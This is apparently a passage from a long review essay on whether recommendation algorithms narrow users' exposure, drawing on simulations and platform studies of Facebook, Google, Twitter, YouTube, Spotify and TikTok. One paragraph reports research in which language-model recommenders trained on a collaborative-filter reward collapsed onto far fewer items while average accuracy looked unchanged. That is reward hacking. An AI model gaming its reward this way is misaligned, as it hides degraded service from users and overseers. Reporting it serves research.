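X's feed sorts posts by predicted engagement, so it is closest to the bottom row, although its variety rules soften the effect. Misleading data and always picking the top item are therefore separate causes of narrowing, and fixing one doesn't fix the other. De Pasquale and colleagues similarly argue that even a perfect predictor would distribute attention very unequally among creators, because a tiny difference in score can decide who gets the top place.

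### Reproducing a preference or amplifying it

In 2018, the Netflix researcher Harald Steck proposed a standard for when a ranking reproduces a preference. According to *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of later work, Steck thought that someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films should get recommendations in about the same ratio. In the example above, the user's preference is 60/40, because clicks divide that way when the feed offers both topics equally. By Steck's standard, showing the topics 60/40 reproduces that preference, while showing them 88/12 amplifies it.

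A platform can meet Steck's standard and still narrow what a person sees if its ranking has already influenced what they watched. If it matched each feed to the user's latest clicks, it would be following the rule in the top row of the table, and it could meet the standard every month while the feed went from 50% A to 98%.

A system can maximise accuracy without amplifying a preference. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) considers a user who wants a romance on 70% of evenings and an action film on 30%. If the system scores each film as if the others weren't there and adds up the scores, the best list of ten is all romances. But the user will watch only one film, so an eighth romance adds little to a list that already has seven. In the model, the *k*th film of a genre adds value in proportion to the chance that the user wants that genre, divided by *k*.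 An eighth romance adds 0.7/8, or 0.088, while a third action film adds 0.3/3, or 0.1. The best list has seven romances and three action films, as Steck proposed.

### Early models of the loop

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, named the data problem "algorithmic confounding". They simulated 100 users with fixed tastes and added ten new items at each step. They compared four common kinds of recommender with random recommendations and with an ideal system that knew every user's true tastes. When they trained the recommenders only once, similar users consumed slightly more of the same items, but the effect soon faded. When they retrained the recommenders at every step, the overlap kept growing beyond what the ideal system produced, with no corresponding benefit to users. The users who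 benefited least generally had the most overlap.

This is good evidence that retraining can cause harm even if nobody's tastes change. But Chaney and colleagues measured how much users' choices overlapped, not how varied each user's choices were, and two people who read all the same things can still both read widely.

Other early models let tastes change too. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), a click slightly raises or lowers the user's interest in an item, depending on the item, and ignoring the item has the opposite effect. The simulated recommenders showed five items at a time for 5,000 steps. All except the random one soon settled on the five items whose appeal grew fastest with clicks. The two systems with perfect knowledge of the user did so first, so better prediction made the narrowing faster.

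Jiang and colleagues proved that under fairly mild conditions, a user's interest in an item that keeps appearing eventually becomes extreme, even if the system recommends at random. They suggest continually adding new items and limiting how often any one of them appears. This is practical for individual posts, since people write new ones all the time, but a platform can't keep inventing new topics. A football fan's feed could therefore consist entirely of football even if no clip is ever repeated.

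*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) models a single reader and articles that take one of two sides. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and a reader at 0.2 clicks on 60% of the articles they agree with and 40% of those they disagree with. Each headline shifts the reader's opinion a little, even without a click, while their original opinion pulls it back. Suppose these two influences are equally strong, and the system has learned which side gets more clicks per impression and shows it 90% of the time. The reader's average opinion then settles at 0.5, where the click rates are 75% and 25%. If the system chose articles at random, the average would settle at 0.1, but the reader would click on only 50% of articles instead of 70%.

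Dividing clicks by impressions doesn't protect this reader, because the preference is real by the time the system measures it. But both models assume that exposure changes people's tastes, and only experiments on people can show whether it does and by how much.

### A loop that runs through other people

A ranking can also adapt to the behavior of users as a group. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of loop in a simulation and then with real people. As in D'Ignazi and Starnini's news-selection study, participants chose one of ten articles. In this study, they could then like or share it, and more popular articles moved up the list for the next participant.

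The researchers first measured the behaviour of 432 Americans who saw articles in random order. People were about twice as likely to click on an article at the top as on the same article at the bottom. They chose articles that matched their own position about one and a half to two times as often as chance would predict. Those with extreme views liked or shared nearly half of the articles they clicked on, compared with 30–40% for everyone else.

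Another 1,534 people then took part in the live loop, which had two versions. In the neutral version, everyone shared one ranking and each click counted for 1 point. In the second version, left, centre and right each had a separate ranking, and a click followed by a like or share counted for 101 points. People on the left and right clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side in the second version than in the neutral one, and 15–20% less on centrist articles. For right-leaning participants, the average position of centrist articles fell from 2.4 to 5.5, while that of extreme-right articles rose from 7.7 to 3.2. People in the centre clicked much the same way in both versions.

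The simulation predicted this well, with a correlation of 0.97 between its click shares and the real ones. That makes it more credible than simulations never compared with human behaviour. But the live experiment changed personalisation and the reward for likes together, so only the simulation can separate their effects. It suggests that personalisation had the larger effect. There were also only three independent runs for each topic and version, too few to test the differences between runs statistically.

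Each participant saw each topic only once, so nobody's own past clicks narrowed their list. The lists changed because of what earlier participants did, particularly those with extreme views, who like and share more. Moderate users can therefore get a more extreme feed without having done anything to cause it. Their preferences explain why they click on an article from their own side, but not why it was ranked near the top.

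### One person's variety and everyone's variety

Suppose ten people each read about a different subject. If a recommender gets them all to read about the same three popular subjects, each person reads more widely, but the group's range shrinks from ten subjects to three. Researchers call this combination the "diversity paradox". Because of it, a fall in a platform's overall variety can be mistaken for evidence that individuals are seeing less variety.

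In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) tested the paradox with simulations based on the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They ran eight recommenders for two simulated years, retraining them monthly. They also varied how often, from never to always, users picked from the recommender's list of 20 items instead of choosing for themselves.

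The results below use the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every item gets equal attention and approaches 1 when a few get nearly all of it. On Last.fm, people who relied more on recommendations spread their listening more evenly. On Amazon, individuals spread their purchases about as evenly as before, but purchases as a whole became more concentrated. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient for all purchases was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everyone did. In one comparison from that simulation, coffee sold 36% more when users followed 80% of recommendations than when they followed 20%, while an electrical outlet sold 86% less.

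When Barlacchi and colleagues instead followed users over time, each user's consumption became less even, however much that user relied on recommendations. They conclude that the gain in individual variety is an illusion and that the feedback loop steadily reduces it. This goes too far, because consumption also became less even among users who never followed a recommendation. The cause is probably the rule for choosing without recommendations. It draws 40% of a user's options from past favourites and another 40% from whatever is popular, which would narrow what people consume even without an algorithm.

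The measure of variety also needs careful interpretation. With one recommender, Last.fm users' listening appeared to become more varied mainly because they divided it more evenly among artists they already played, while discovering little new music.

### Recommenders that write their answers

A conventional recommender scores items from a list of candidates. A generative recommender writes out the code or title of the next item piece by piece, much as a chatbot writes text. Since different items can share parts of a code, it isn't obvious whether generating items this way should widen or narrow what people see.

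Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, compared two generative systems with two conventional ones over 15 rounds of retraining. They simulated users with language models, which they gave the purchase histories of real Amazon customers, 5,000 for office products and 20,000 for toys and games. The generative systems generally kept each user's exposure broader and made users' feeds converge more slowly. But the range of product codes they produced still shrank over time. It shrank less in larger models, and also when the codes described what a product was instead of who had bought it.

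Yang and colleagues simulated users because it is very hard to run many rounds of such an experiment on people and keep everything else constant. In a simulation, researchers can give the same users several different rankings and test whether a mechanism is sufficient to cause narrowing. They can't establish that real people behave like the simulated users, and the result may depend heavily on details of the simulated behaviour. In this simulation, every user has to pick one item from the list in every round. A real user who is tired of toys can search for something else or close the app, and either would weaken the loop.

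Generative systems can also narrow sharply during training. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded language models for recommending items that scored well with a collaborative filter, a system that predicts what people will like from the choices of similar people. The number of products ranked first for at least one user fell from 1,317 to 837 for beauty products and from 840 to 169 for sports products. For beauty products, a standard measure of accuracy barely changed, from 8.51% to 8.43%. But accuracy fell by between 9% and 56% across the four main tests for users whose next choice was a moderately popular item, which a company watching only the average could easily have missed.

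News readers' real histories show a similar pattern. Ishihara (2026), in *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity*, trained a language model on about 20 million reading sessions from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. For each of 193,815 headlines, the model wrote the headline it predicted a reader would open next. Readers' most common next choices included 101,026 different headlines, but the model's answers included only 20,689. It gave one partly garbled headline 25,840 times.

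Ishihara attributes the concentration to the model memorising headlines that appear often in its training data and then producing them in unrelated contexts. The correlations fit this explanation but are moderate, between about 0.2 and 0.33. When Ishihara removed repeated targets from the training data, the number of different headlines nearly doubled, but correct predictions fell from 2,461 to 81. The new training set was also a hundredth of the size, so it is unclear what caused either change. Some of the concentration may be sensible. If only one person opened an article, that person's next click is a poor guide to anyone else's, so a popular article is a safer guess.

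This last problem can occur without memorisation or a bad objective. In *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025), a system is designed to give everyone what they like but can measure their tastes only roughly. Suppose 10% of people have a minority taste, and the system's measurements for the two groups follow bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart. The system does best by recommending the minority's content to only 6% of people. This gives 98% of the majority what they like, but only 46% of the minority.

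Other kinds of error can favour the minority, giving its content up to twice its fair share. This seems to be possible even when the errors are symmetric, though Haupt states that it isn't. For example, a test that identifies members of both groups correctly 95% of the time is symmetric, and a system that relied on it would recommend the minority's content to 14% of people. Bell-curve errors, however, push a feed toward the majority.

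### Reweighting and exploration

Inverse-propensity weighting is one way to correct the data. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) applied it to recommender systems. The system divides each click by the probability that the item would be shown, so a click on a rarely shown item counts for more. In the 60/40 example, this gives the same answer as dividing clicks by impressions. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting could make simulated users better off and less alike.

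The weights become a problem when the feed is already narrow. After ten rounds of the loop, a click on B would count as much as 58 clicks on A. A feed of 100 posts would have about two on B, so the estimated click rate for B could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. There is a 36% chance that the user opens neither, in which case a system that acted on the estimate would drop B and never collect the data to correct the error. *Uncertainty Calibration for Counterfactual Propensity Estimation in Recommendation* (2023) describes a variant that rescales the weights to make the estimates steadier. According to *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (2019), the probabilities are also hard to estimate accurately in real systems.

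Exploration avoids some of this by showing items that the model is unsure about. If the system in the example gave A 90 places out of 100 and divided the other ten equally between the topics, the user would click on 59 posts instead of 60. The system would keep learning about B and would detect changes in the user's tastes. But the feed would still be 95% A, so exploration doesn't necessarily make it varied. Jiang and colleagues found that exploration can even speed up narrowing by helping the system find the items that hook the user fastest.

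The best evidence from a real platform comes from *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a study of a Google short-video platform with billions of users. Ordinary experiments there tend to make exploration look useless or harmful, partly because a new video that one group discovers becomes available to the other group too. The researchers therefore split the videos as well as the users, for example by giving 5% of users access to a separate 5% of videos. One group's feed reserved some places for new or little-seen videos.

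Over three months, about 50% more videos became successful in that group, whether success meant 10,000 positive reactions or 10 million. The gap in early successes also kept widening, because creators in that group made more videos that found an audience. This shows that a ranking without exploration can leave much good material undiscovered. Individual users may not have seen a wider range of subjects, though, because the system chose little-seen videos that were similar to what each user had watched before. A football fan, for example, may just have been shown more obscure football videos.

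De Pasquale and colleagues argue that a platform should pursue variety continuously, because the loop can undo a one-time correction. In the 60/40 example, if the company reset the feed to 50/50 but left the rule alone, A would be back at 88% five rounds later.

### Users who click in order to steer

All of these models treat a click as a sign of what the user likes at that moment. But many users know that the system tracks their clicks, and they choose what to click with that in mind. This makes the user a sender in roughly Crawford and Sobel's sense, since the user knows their own tastes and the system has to infer them.

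In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and tested this on 750 people. Participants who read that the system mainly tracked likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who read that it mainly tracked listening time. People also behaved differently if they expected personal recommendations at the end, which suggests that they weren't just following a hint from the experimenters. Nearly half said they adapted their behavior like this on the platforms they normally use. Some ignored songs or videos they liked to avoid being flooded with similar ones.

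*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports a survey in which nearly 60% of respondents said they actively managed their TikTok feeds. One liked animal videos and comedy to get away from dark material. Another hid an interest in hiking from the app. The respondents were online workers describing their own habits, so the true share among all users could be quite different.

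The model in the same paper assumes that the system wants what the user wants, so the preference gap is zero. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the user could then tell the truth. But a click is not cheap talk, because the user has to spend time on the video, and it gives the system only a noisy signal. Suppose someone enjoys both popular comedy and videos about medieval locks. If the system takes clicks at face value, watching the comedy makes this person look like everybody else, and the system may stop recommending lock videos. The safest course is to skip the comedy and watch every lock video, including the dull ones. The person's record, and then their feed, becomes narrower than their taste because they were trying to keep the lock videos.

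Haupt and colleagues suggest that platforms could promise not to count clicks on content nearly everyone likes. They could also recommend minority content more often than the data seem to justify, or choose a new user's first videos so the user's reactions reveal more.

Strategic clicking can also counteract the loop. To hold the feed at 60/40 under the rule that follows the last round's clicks, the user in the example would have to open posts on both topics at the same rate, which means skipping a third of the posts about A they would otherwise open. The log would then show no preference between A and B, although the user has one. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, show that such behaviour can help a platform in the short run but make its data unreliable for predicting what users would do under a different algorithm. Researchers therefore can't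 rely on click records alone to tell whether a ranking amplifies a preference.

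## Does ranking narrow exposure beyond what users choose?

All four explanations assume that some narrowing occurs. In 2016, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues doubted that software was causing much of it. Few news sites personalised their pages at the time. Personalisation changed about 11% of Google searches, and nobody had a benchmark for judging whether that was a lot. People who read partisan outlets also read more mainstream news than average, so they still came across other opinions. Companies also seemed bad at prediction, since people clicked on only 0.1% to 0.5% of targeted advertisements.

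The argument from advertising was weak even then, because people may ignore advertisements that match their interests well, and a ranking only has to predict which of two posts someone is more likely to open. The rest of the case depended largely on how little personalised news people used. The reviewers warned that problems could arise if the technology improved and personalised news became people's main source of information.

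Scepticism about filter bubbles is best supported for search engines. *Novelty in News Search*, a study of the 2020 American elections, describes the worry as overstated and notes that search engines can lead people to a wider range of news sources. The evidence on social media is more divided, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers compared the feed with.

### Friends, ranking and clicks on Facebook

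The best-known attempt to measure how much of the narrowing comes from users and how much from the ranking is *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), by Facebook researchers Bakshy, Messing and Adamic. They studied 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles. For six months from July 2014, they tracked 226,000 stories about politics and other serious news, recording which ones a user's friends shared, which reached the user's screen and which the user opened. They counted a story as coming from "the other side" if most of the people who shared it had the opposite politics to the user.

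| Share of stories from the other side | Liberal users | Conservative users |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random people on Facebook | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by the user's friends | 24% | 35% |
| On screen after ranking | 22.5% | 33.8% |
| Opened by the user | 21.5% | 29.8% |

The last two rows follow from four ratios in the paper. Ranking made a story from the other side 8% less likely than a like-minded one to reach a liberal's screen, and 5% less likely to reach a conservative's. Liberals were then 6% less likely to click on it and conservatives 17% less likely, after allowing for its position in the feed. (The summary that the journal *Science* attached to the paper gives 15% for ranking and 70% for clicks, which doesn't match the text.)

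Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choice limited exposure more than ranking did. That is true for conservatives, but for liberals, ranking limited exposure slightly more than their choices about what to click. Both effects on liberals were small compared with the effect of their friends, whose sharing filtered out almost half of the conservative stories before ranking.

Facebook recommends friends, pages and groups, so a user's network may not be entirely the user's own choice. The study couldn't measure how far those recommendations had shaped anyone's network. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), Messing accepted that the 2015 paper had ignored this. Critics also objected to the sample. People who announce their politics on their profiles may choose friends and stories in a more partisan way than others do, and they may also give the ranking system more information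 to use. The study therefore can't show how much of the narrowing comes from ranking and how much from users' choices for everyone else.

### Counting websites or counting pages

González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, avoided the small-sample problem by studying 208 million American users during the 2020 election. Their segregation index is 0 when liberals and conservatives see the same things and 1 when they see nothing in common. They reported more segregation in what people saw than in what they could have seen, and still more in what they engaged with.

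In a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), Messing disputed the first of these increases. It appears when researchers count websites but disappears from the overall figures when they count individual pages. To see how this can happen, suppose liberals and conservatives can each see 100 links. Half go to partisan sites that only their own side reads, and half go to YouTube, where the two sides see entirely different videos. Segregation is 1 when counted by page but 0.5 when counted by website, because YouTube counts as a shared source. If the ranking then favours the other sites, so that YouTube supplies 20 of every 100 links, the website index rises to 0.8 and the page index stays at 1, although nobody's feed has become more partisan.

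Messing suggests that links to sites with mixed content, such as YouTube and Reddit, may have done badly in Facebook's ranking, which would produce this pattern. González-Bailón and Lazer replied in the same exchange that an average of about zero hides two real effects. Ranking increased segregation in what people saw from other users and from pages, and strongly reduced it in what they saw from groups. Both sides can be right. The page count is better for a question about viewpoints, and it gives little support to the idea that Facebook's ranking separated people overall, though it does show that the ranking was not neutral.

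An experiment by Andrew Guess and colleagues during the same election gave some of about 23,000 Facebook users a chronological feed. According to Messing, the ranked feed contained more content from both like-minded and opposing sources than the chronological feed did, and less from sources in between. Among political posts alone, it contained less from like-minded sources. González-Bailón and Lazer put more weight on the overall rise in like-minded posts. A feed with less content from sources in between is hard to call narrower or broader, because it becomes more partisan in both directions while its average slant may barely change.

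A field experiment by the economist Ro'ee Levy, published in 2021, provided clearer evidence that ranking narrows exposure beyond what users choose. Levy recruited about 37,000 American Facebook users and offered randomly chosen groups subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets on the platform. A browser extension recorded what then appeared in a smaller group's feeds. Even among outlets people had subscribed to, Facebook was less likely to show them posts from those that opposed their politics.

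This comes close to the comparison the question needs, but those subscriptions were a weak sign of preference. People subscribed because a researcher suggested it, and some may have had little interest in reading the posts. A ranking that correctly predicted their lack of interest would have produced the same result.

### What people search for and what they open

Search gives users more control because they type in a subject before the search engine ranks anything. In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022, published in *Nature* in 2023), Robertson, Green and colleagues asked volunteers to install a browser extension that saved the results Google showed them. They scored each news site from −1 (shared on Twitter only by Democrats) to 1 (shared only by Republicans). The table gives the gap in scores between the average strong Republican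 and the average strong Democrat.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News sites in Google's results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results that people opened | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news sites they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Google showed people a less partisan mix than they chose, and differences in their search terms and demographics explained most of the small gap between users in what it showed them. After Robertson and colleagues controlled for search terms, strong Republicans still opened more right-leaning results than independents did, but strong Democrats did not open significantly more left-leaning ones.

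This is good evidence that Google wasn't separating these users by party, but weaker evidence that users did all the separating themselves. The bottom row includes sites that people reached through Facebook or Twitter, so some of what looks like free choice may reflect their ranking. The samples were also modest, with search results from 276 people in 2018 and 459 in 2020, all on desktop computers.

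Scoring whole websites may also hide selection by users. Stray and colleagues mention some evidence that committed conservatives who read the *New York Times* pick the articles closest to their own views. A study that gives every article in the paper the same score can't detect this.

### A news app and the problem of few clicks

The Facebook and Google studies measured political slant. The most detailed recent evidence on variety comes from *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), in which Park examined a mobile news app's logs from the first half of 2026. The logs cover 1,583 users, 95,143 items in their personal recommendation lists and 17,512 clicks. Park measured variety as the entropy of categories and of publishers, dividing each by the highest value possible for the number present, so a score of 1 means a perfectly even spread.

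Entropy across publishers was 0.91 in the recommendations and 0.63 in the clicks. Across news categories, it was 0.84 in the recommendations and 0.54 in the clicks. The largest category made up 37% of recommendations but 69% of clicks. One possible explanation is that the app offered variety and its users turned it down.

But anyone who clicks rarely will look narrow, whatever their tastes. Suppose a feed is half football and half politics, which gives it an entropy of 1 bit, and a user opens two posts at random. Half the time the posts are on different topics, and the clicks also have an entropy of 1 bit. The other half of the time they are on the same topic, and the entropy is 0. The average is 0.5 bits, so this user appears to have halved the feed's variety despite having no preference. With five random clicks the average is 0.83 bits, and with ten it is 0.92.

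Park corrected for this with count matching. If a user clicked on five articles, the method draws five at random from everything the app recommended to that user and measures their entropy. It repeats the draw 300 times and takes the average, which is roughly the entropy the clicks would have had if the user had chosen at random. A short click history can't explain any remaining gap between that average and the entropy of the actual clicks.

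For the average user, the gap in category entropy was 0.288 before this correction. Among the 284 users with at least five clicks, the gap after matching was only 0.032. Among users with at least ten, it was 0.010, which is close to nothing, and the gap across publishers was no longer reliable. (Some of this drop may come from leaving out the people with the fewest clicks, whose raw gaps were probably the largest.)

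Two other measures held up better. For 251 users with fuller records, the largest category's share was 6.9 percentage points higher in the clicks than in an equal number of recommendations. The sum of the squared category shares, which reaches 1 when everything falls into one category, was 0.082 higher. Both measures reflect differences that Park's version of entropy doesn't. Someone who divides their reading equally between two categories gets the same perfect entropy score as someone who divides it equally among ten, but the sum of squares is 0.5 for the first reader and 0.1 for the second. So users did concentrate on their favourite categories, but only mildly.

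Park also found a large difference between the two mixes, 0.471 on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means nothing in common. Count matching makes the samples the same size, but it doesn't remove the effect of chance on this measure. Two random pairs of posts from the same half-football feed would differ by 0.28 on average on this scale. Without a similar baseline for the app, 0.471 is hard to interpret.

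### Clicks from outside the list

A likely reason for the fall from 0.91 to 0.63 across publishers is that most clicks came from other parts of the app. Where Park could check, only 11.3% of clicks were on an article in the user's recommendation list for that day. A list of the same length, drawn at random from all the articles recommended to anyone that day, would have included the clicked article 9.1% of the time. A shortage of clicks can't explain the fall, because the figures pool the clicks of all users, and more than 17,000 clicks are enough.

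Headline sections led users to 65% of the articles they opened. If those sections show everyone much the same stories, clicks will concentrate on a few publishers even when readers have broad tastes. The concentration that remains after count matching could have the same cause, so it isn't clear evidence of users' preferences.

The app's logs also contain the interests that users selected. These included the user's most-read category 77% of the time, compared with 62% when Park shuffled the lists of interests among users. They overlapped much less with the user's top three categories as a whole. Stated interests are thus a rough guide to what someone will read, but they don't show what the same person would have read without any ranking.

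The audit doesn't support the idea that this app's recommendations confined people to a narrower range than they read. It also can't show that users would have read more narrowly without the recommendations, because everyone had them and most clicks had little to do with them.

There is clearer evidence that the feed on another news app, SmartNews, follows its users' preferences in tone. Noh and Soroka, in *Negativity Biases Online* (2025), analysed about 25,000 users over six months and found that personalised feeds reflected how strongly each user had previously favoured negative stories. The app therefore at least reproduced this preference, though it did not necessarily amplify it.

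### Where the correction matters

Count matching matters whenever researchers compare the variety of a long list with that of a short one. For example, researchers who find that people use more outlets online than offline should check whether those people also read more often online. Count matching matters much less for averages. If 30% of a feed is conservative, five random clicks will also be 30% conservative on average, so a small number of clicks can't explain the partisan gaps on Facebook and Google.

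Another finding about Google Search is weaker. In 2020, 25% of participants accounted for 90% of the times unreliable news appeared in search results, but only 7% accounted for 90% of the clicks on such results. Robertson and colleagues took this as a sign that a few people drive the problem. That may be right, but clicks on unreliable results were rare, and thirty clicks, for example, can come from at most thirty people.

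### Replacing the user or the recommendations

Experiments help separate the effects of ranking and user choice by changing one while holding the other fixed. In 2024, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues did this on YouTube using "counterfactual bots." Each bot first watched the same videos as a real person. Some bots then kept copying that person, while others followed YouTube's recommendations according to a fixed rule. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan, and the difference was largest for people who watched a lot of partisan material.

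Those people's own choices were narrower than the recommendations. This is the strongest evidence for user choice on any of these platforms, because the two bots began with identical histories. But a rule poorly represents how a person chooses, since a person may pick the one partisan video from a mostly moderate list. The study also measured only partisanship, and a feed of moderate videos can still cover only one subject.

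In 2020, David Holtz and colleagues reported the reverse of the diversity paradox in an experiment with more than 800,000 Spotify subscribers. Some received podcast recommendations based on their own music listening, and the rest saw podcasts that were popular with people of similar demographics. The personalised group streamed 29% more podcasts, but its average listener heard 11.5% less variety. Variety across all listeners rose by 6% because different people were now hearing different podcasts.

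The number of streams probably doesn't explain the loss of individual variety. People who streamed more should have scored higher on variety, so correcting for it would tend to make the loss larger, unless many of the extra streams came from new listeners who tried only one podcast. The experiment compared personal recommendations with a list of popular podcasts, so it shows that they were narrower than general recommendations, but not that they were narrower than what people would have found alone.

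### Twitter with and without ranking

Twitter lets researchers compare a ranked feed with a chronological one for the same account. In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) did this with 18 automated accounts during the 2022 midterm elections. Each account built its follow network starting from one Senate candidate. Twice a day for about three weeks, the researchers collected the first 50 posts from each feed. The accounts never liked or clicked on anything, so the audit measured the ranking's effect before any feedback loop could begin.

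On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), authors whose posts appeared in the ranked feed were about 0.12 further right than those in the chronological feed. The difference between a left-leaning and a right-leaning network was 1.54, so whom an account followed mattered about 13 times as much as the ranking. A uniform shift to the right moves a left-leaning account's feed closer to the middle and a right-leaning account's feed further from it, so it is not the same as narrowing.

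Ranking had larger effects on exposure to election rumours and election posts. Right-leaning accounts saw at least one false or unconfirmed election rumour in 28% of sessions on the ranked feed and 14% on the chronological feed. Election posts made up 25% of what left-leaning accounts saw on the ranked feed and 31% on the chronological feed.

For left-leaning accounts, ranking cut links to unreliable websites from 0.7% of posts to 0.1%. But their share of all links rose from 3.8% to 9%, because the ranked feed contained few links of any kind. This second comparison is also shaky because only 14 links to unreliable websites remained in the ranked feed.

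An account's network isn't purely the user's choice, since Twitter suggests whom to follow. In an earlier audit, Duskin and colleagues found that networks built from these suggestions were more politically mixed than networks built by following people whom existing friends had retweeted. The chronological feed is also broader than a user's list of followed accounts. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), about 39% of the accounts in participants' chronological feeds were ones they didn't follow, mainly because people they did follow had retweeted them. That study also found that right-leaning accounts appeared in the ranked feed more often than following patterns would predict.

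A recent simulation makes a stronger case against ranking. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) models how Italian Twitter users retweeted politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022, with separate settings for what users see and how readily they retweet it. When the researchers replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for everyone, users spread their retweets over more accounts and the audiences of different accounts overlapped more, in every month. Warnings about misinformation and prompts to think about accuracy, which change users' behaviour, left the separation between audiences unchanged and slightly reduced the variety of accounts users retweeted.

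Pisani and colleagues conclude that, for these interventions, changing what people see affects the structure of debate more than changing how they respond. But a prompt to think about accuracy is a minor intervention, so its weak effect doesn't show that users' preferences matter less than the ranking. The slight loss of variety may again be the problem of few clicks, because the prompts reduced retweets. The chronological feed also reduced retweets but increased variety, so that result is harder to dismiss.

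A more serious problem is that the researchers could see only retweets and had to infer what was on people's screens. The model's estimates of variety tracked actual month-to-month changes quite well, with a correlation of 0.85, but were only about half the true level. In the model, people also never retweet an account they didn't retweet the month before, so a simulated feed can redistribute attention among familiar accounts but can't help anyone discover a new one.

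### TikTok

TikTok's main feed doesn't need the user to follow anyone. According to *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), it starts by drawing inferences from signals such as how long a new user watches each video. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites an audit by Baumann and colleagues in which the feed amplified videos that matched an account's interests, often within 200 recommendations. It also cites an estimate that the median user watches about 90 videos a day. At that rate, a user would get through 200 recommendations in little more than two days.

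Audits that use bots can exaggerate how much ranking narrows what people see. Stray and colleagues point out that bots are more rigid than people and may not respond to what they see the way a person would. A bot that watches every cooking video to the end and skips everything else is an extreme user. If a real person behaved like that, a feed full of cooking might be what they wanted.

The 2026 audit partly avoids this problem by testing whether an account can make the feed stop showing unwanted videos. The feed responded to both watch time and explicit signals, but users may still find it hard to get rid of videos they no longer want. Marking a video "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit signal, but TikTok puts that option in an unintuitive place. If a user asks for less of a subject and keeps getting it, their present preferences can't explain the feed. However, the researchers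 controlled these accounts, so the audit can't show how many real users are in that position.

### Why the answers differ

Most comparisons of what people saw with what they opened, including those on Google and among conservatives on Facebook, suggest that user choice narrows exposure more than ranking does. But these comparisons cover only options the ranking had already picked, so they can't rule out narrowing by the ranking itself. Changing the source of recommendations is a fairer test, with mixed results. YouTube's recommendations were less partisan than heavy partisans' own viewing. But Spotify's personal recommendations were narrower than a list of popular podcasts, and Facebook held back posts from opposing outlets that people had agreed to follow.

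How much ranking narrows exposure depends partly on the pool of posts it draws from. The study of Facebook in 2014 covered stories that friends had already shared, so the ranking mostly rearranged a pool that was already one-sided. TikTok's ranking can draw from the whole platform. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) compared a ranking called Hot with a newest-first feed in simulated networks. In the TikTok-like design, the typical message reached 4,563 simulated users under Hot, compared with 10 under newest-first, and a measure of the breadth of exposure fell from 16.9% to 0.2%. Identical runs produced very different levels of information quality, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but the direction is plausible.

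Facebook has also added posts chosen purely by algorithm since 2020, as González-Bailón and Lazer note, and X now includes posts by strangers in its main feed. The older Facebook results therefore probably understate how much ranking can affect what people see there today, but they are still useful evidence about feeds that draw mainly on friends.

The kind of diversity matters just as much. Most people give a platform plenty of evidence about their tastes in music or hobbies, but many read little political news, so the platform has less data on their politics. That would help explain why personalisation narrowed podcast listening while YouTube's recommendations moderated partisan viewing. Even within politics, one measure of diversity can rise while another falls. Duskin and colleagues describe an audit by Jack Bandy and Nicholas Diakopoulos in which Twitter's ranking showed accounts more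 sources but fewer that appealed to both parties. They also cite an experiment in which Smitha Milli and colleagues found no ideological filter bubble on Twitter but more emotional posts hostile to the other side.

Whom people follow and what they search for usually explain more of the political slant in what they see than ranking does. Ranking is more likely to amplify users' tastes in topics, especially in feeds that don't depend on friends, but the evidence for this comes largely from podcasts, bots and simulations. A better test would randomly assign some TikTok users to a feed without personalisation and compare the range of topics they see with the range that users of the personalised feed see. Researchers in Europe could run this test using the feeds without profiling that the Digital Services Act requires.

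## Does ranking change what users later choose?

Both preference-based explanations assume a reader who already has aims or beliefs, and predict which columnist that reader will choose. Neither explains where the aims and beliefs came from. If ranking helped form them, a user's choices don't show what the user would have wanted without ranking.

Suppose the ranked feed shows the football fan a post by an unfamiliar political commentator. The fan likes the post and follows the commentator, whose posts then appear in the fan's chronological feed too. Under the 2016 definitions, the algorithm pre-selected the first post, but the fan self-selected the commentator by deliberately following the account. A researcher who compares the two feeds a month later will attribute the commentator's posts to the fan's taste, although the fan would not have come across the commentator without the ranking.

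### How tastes could follow the feed

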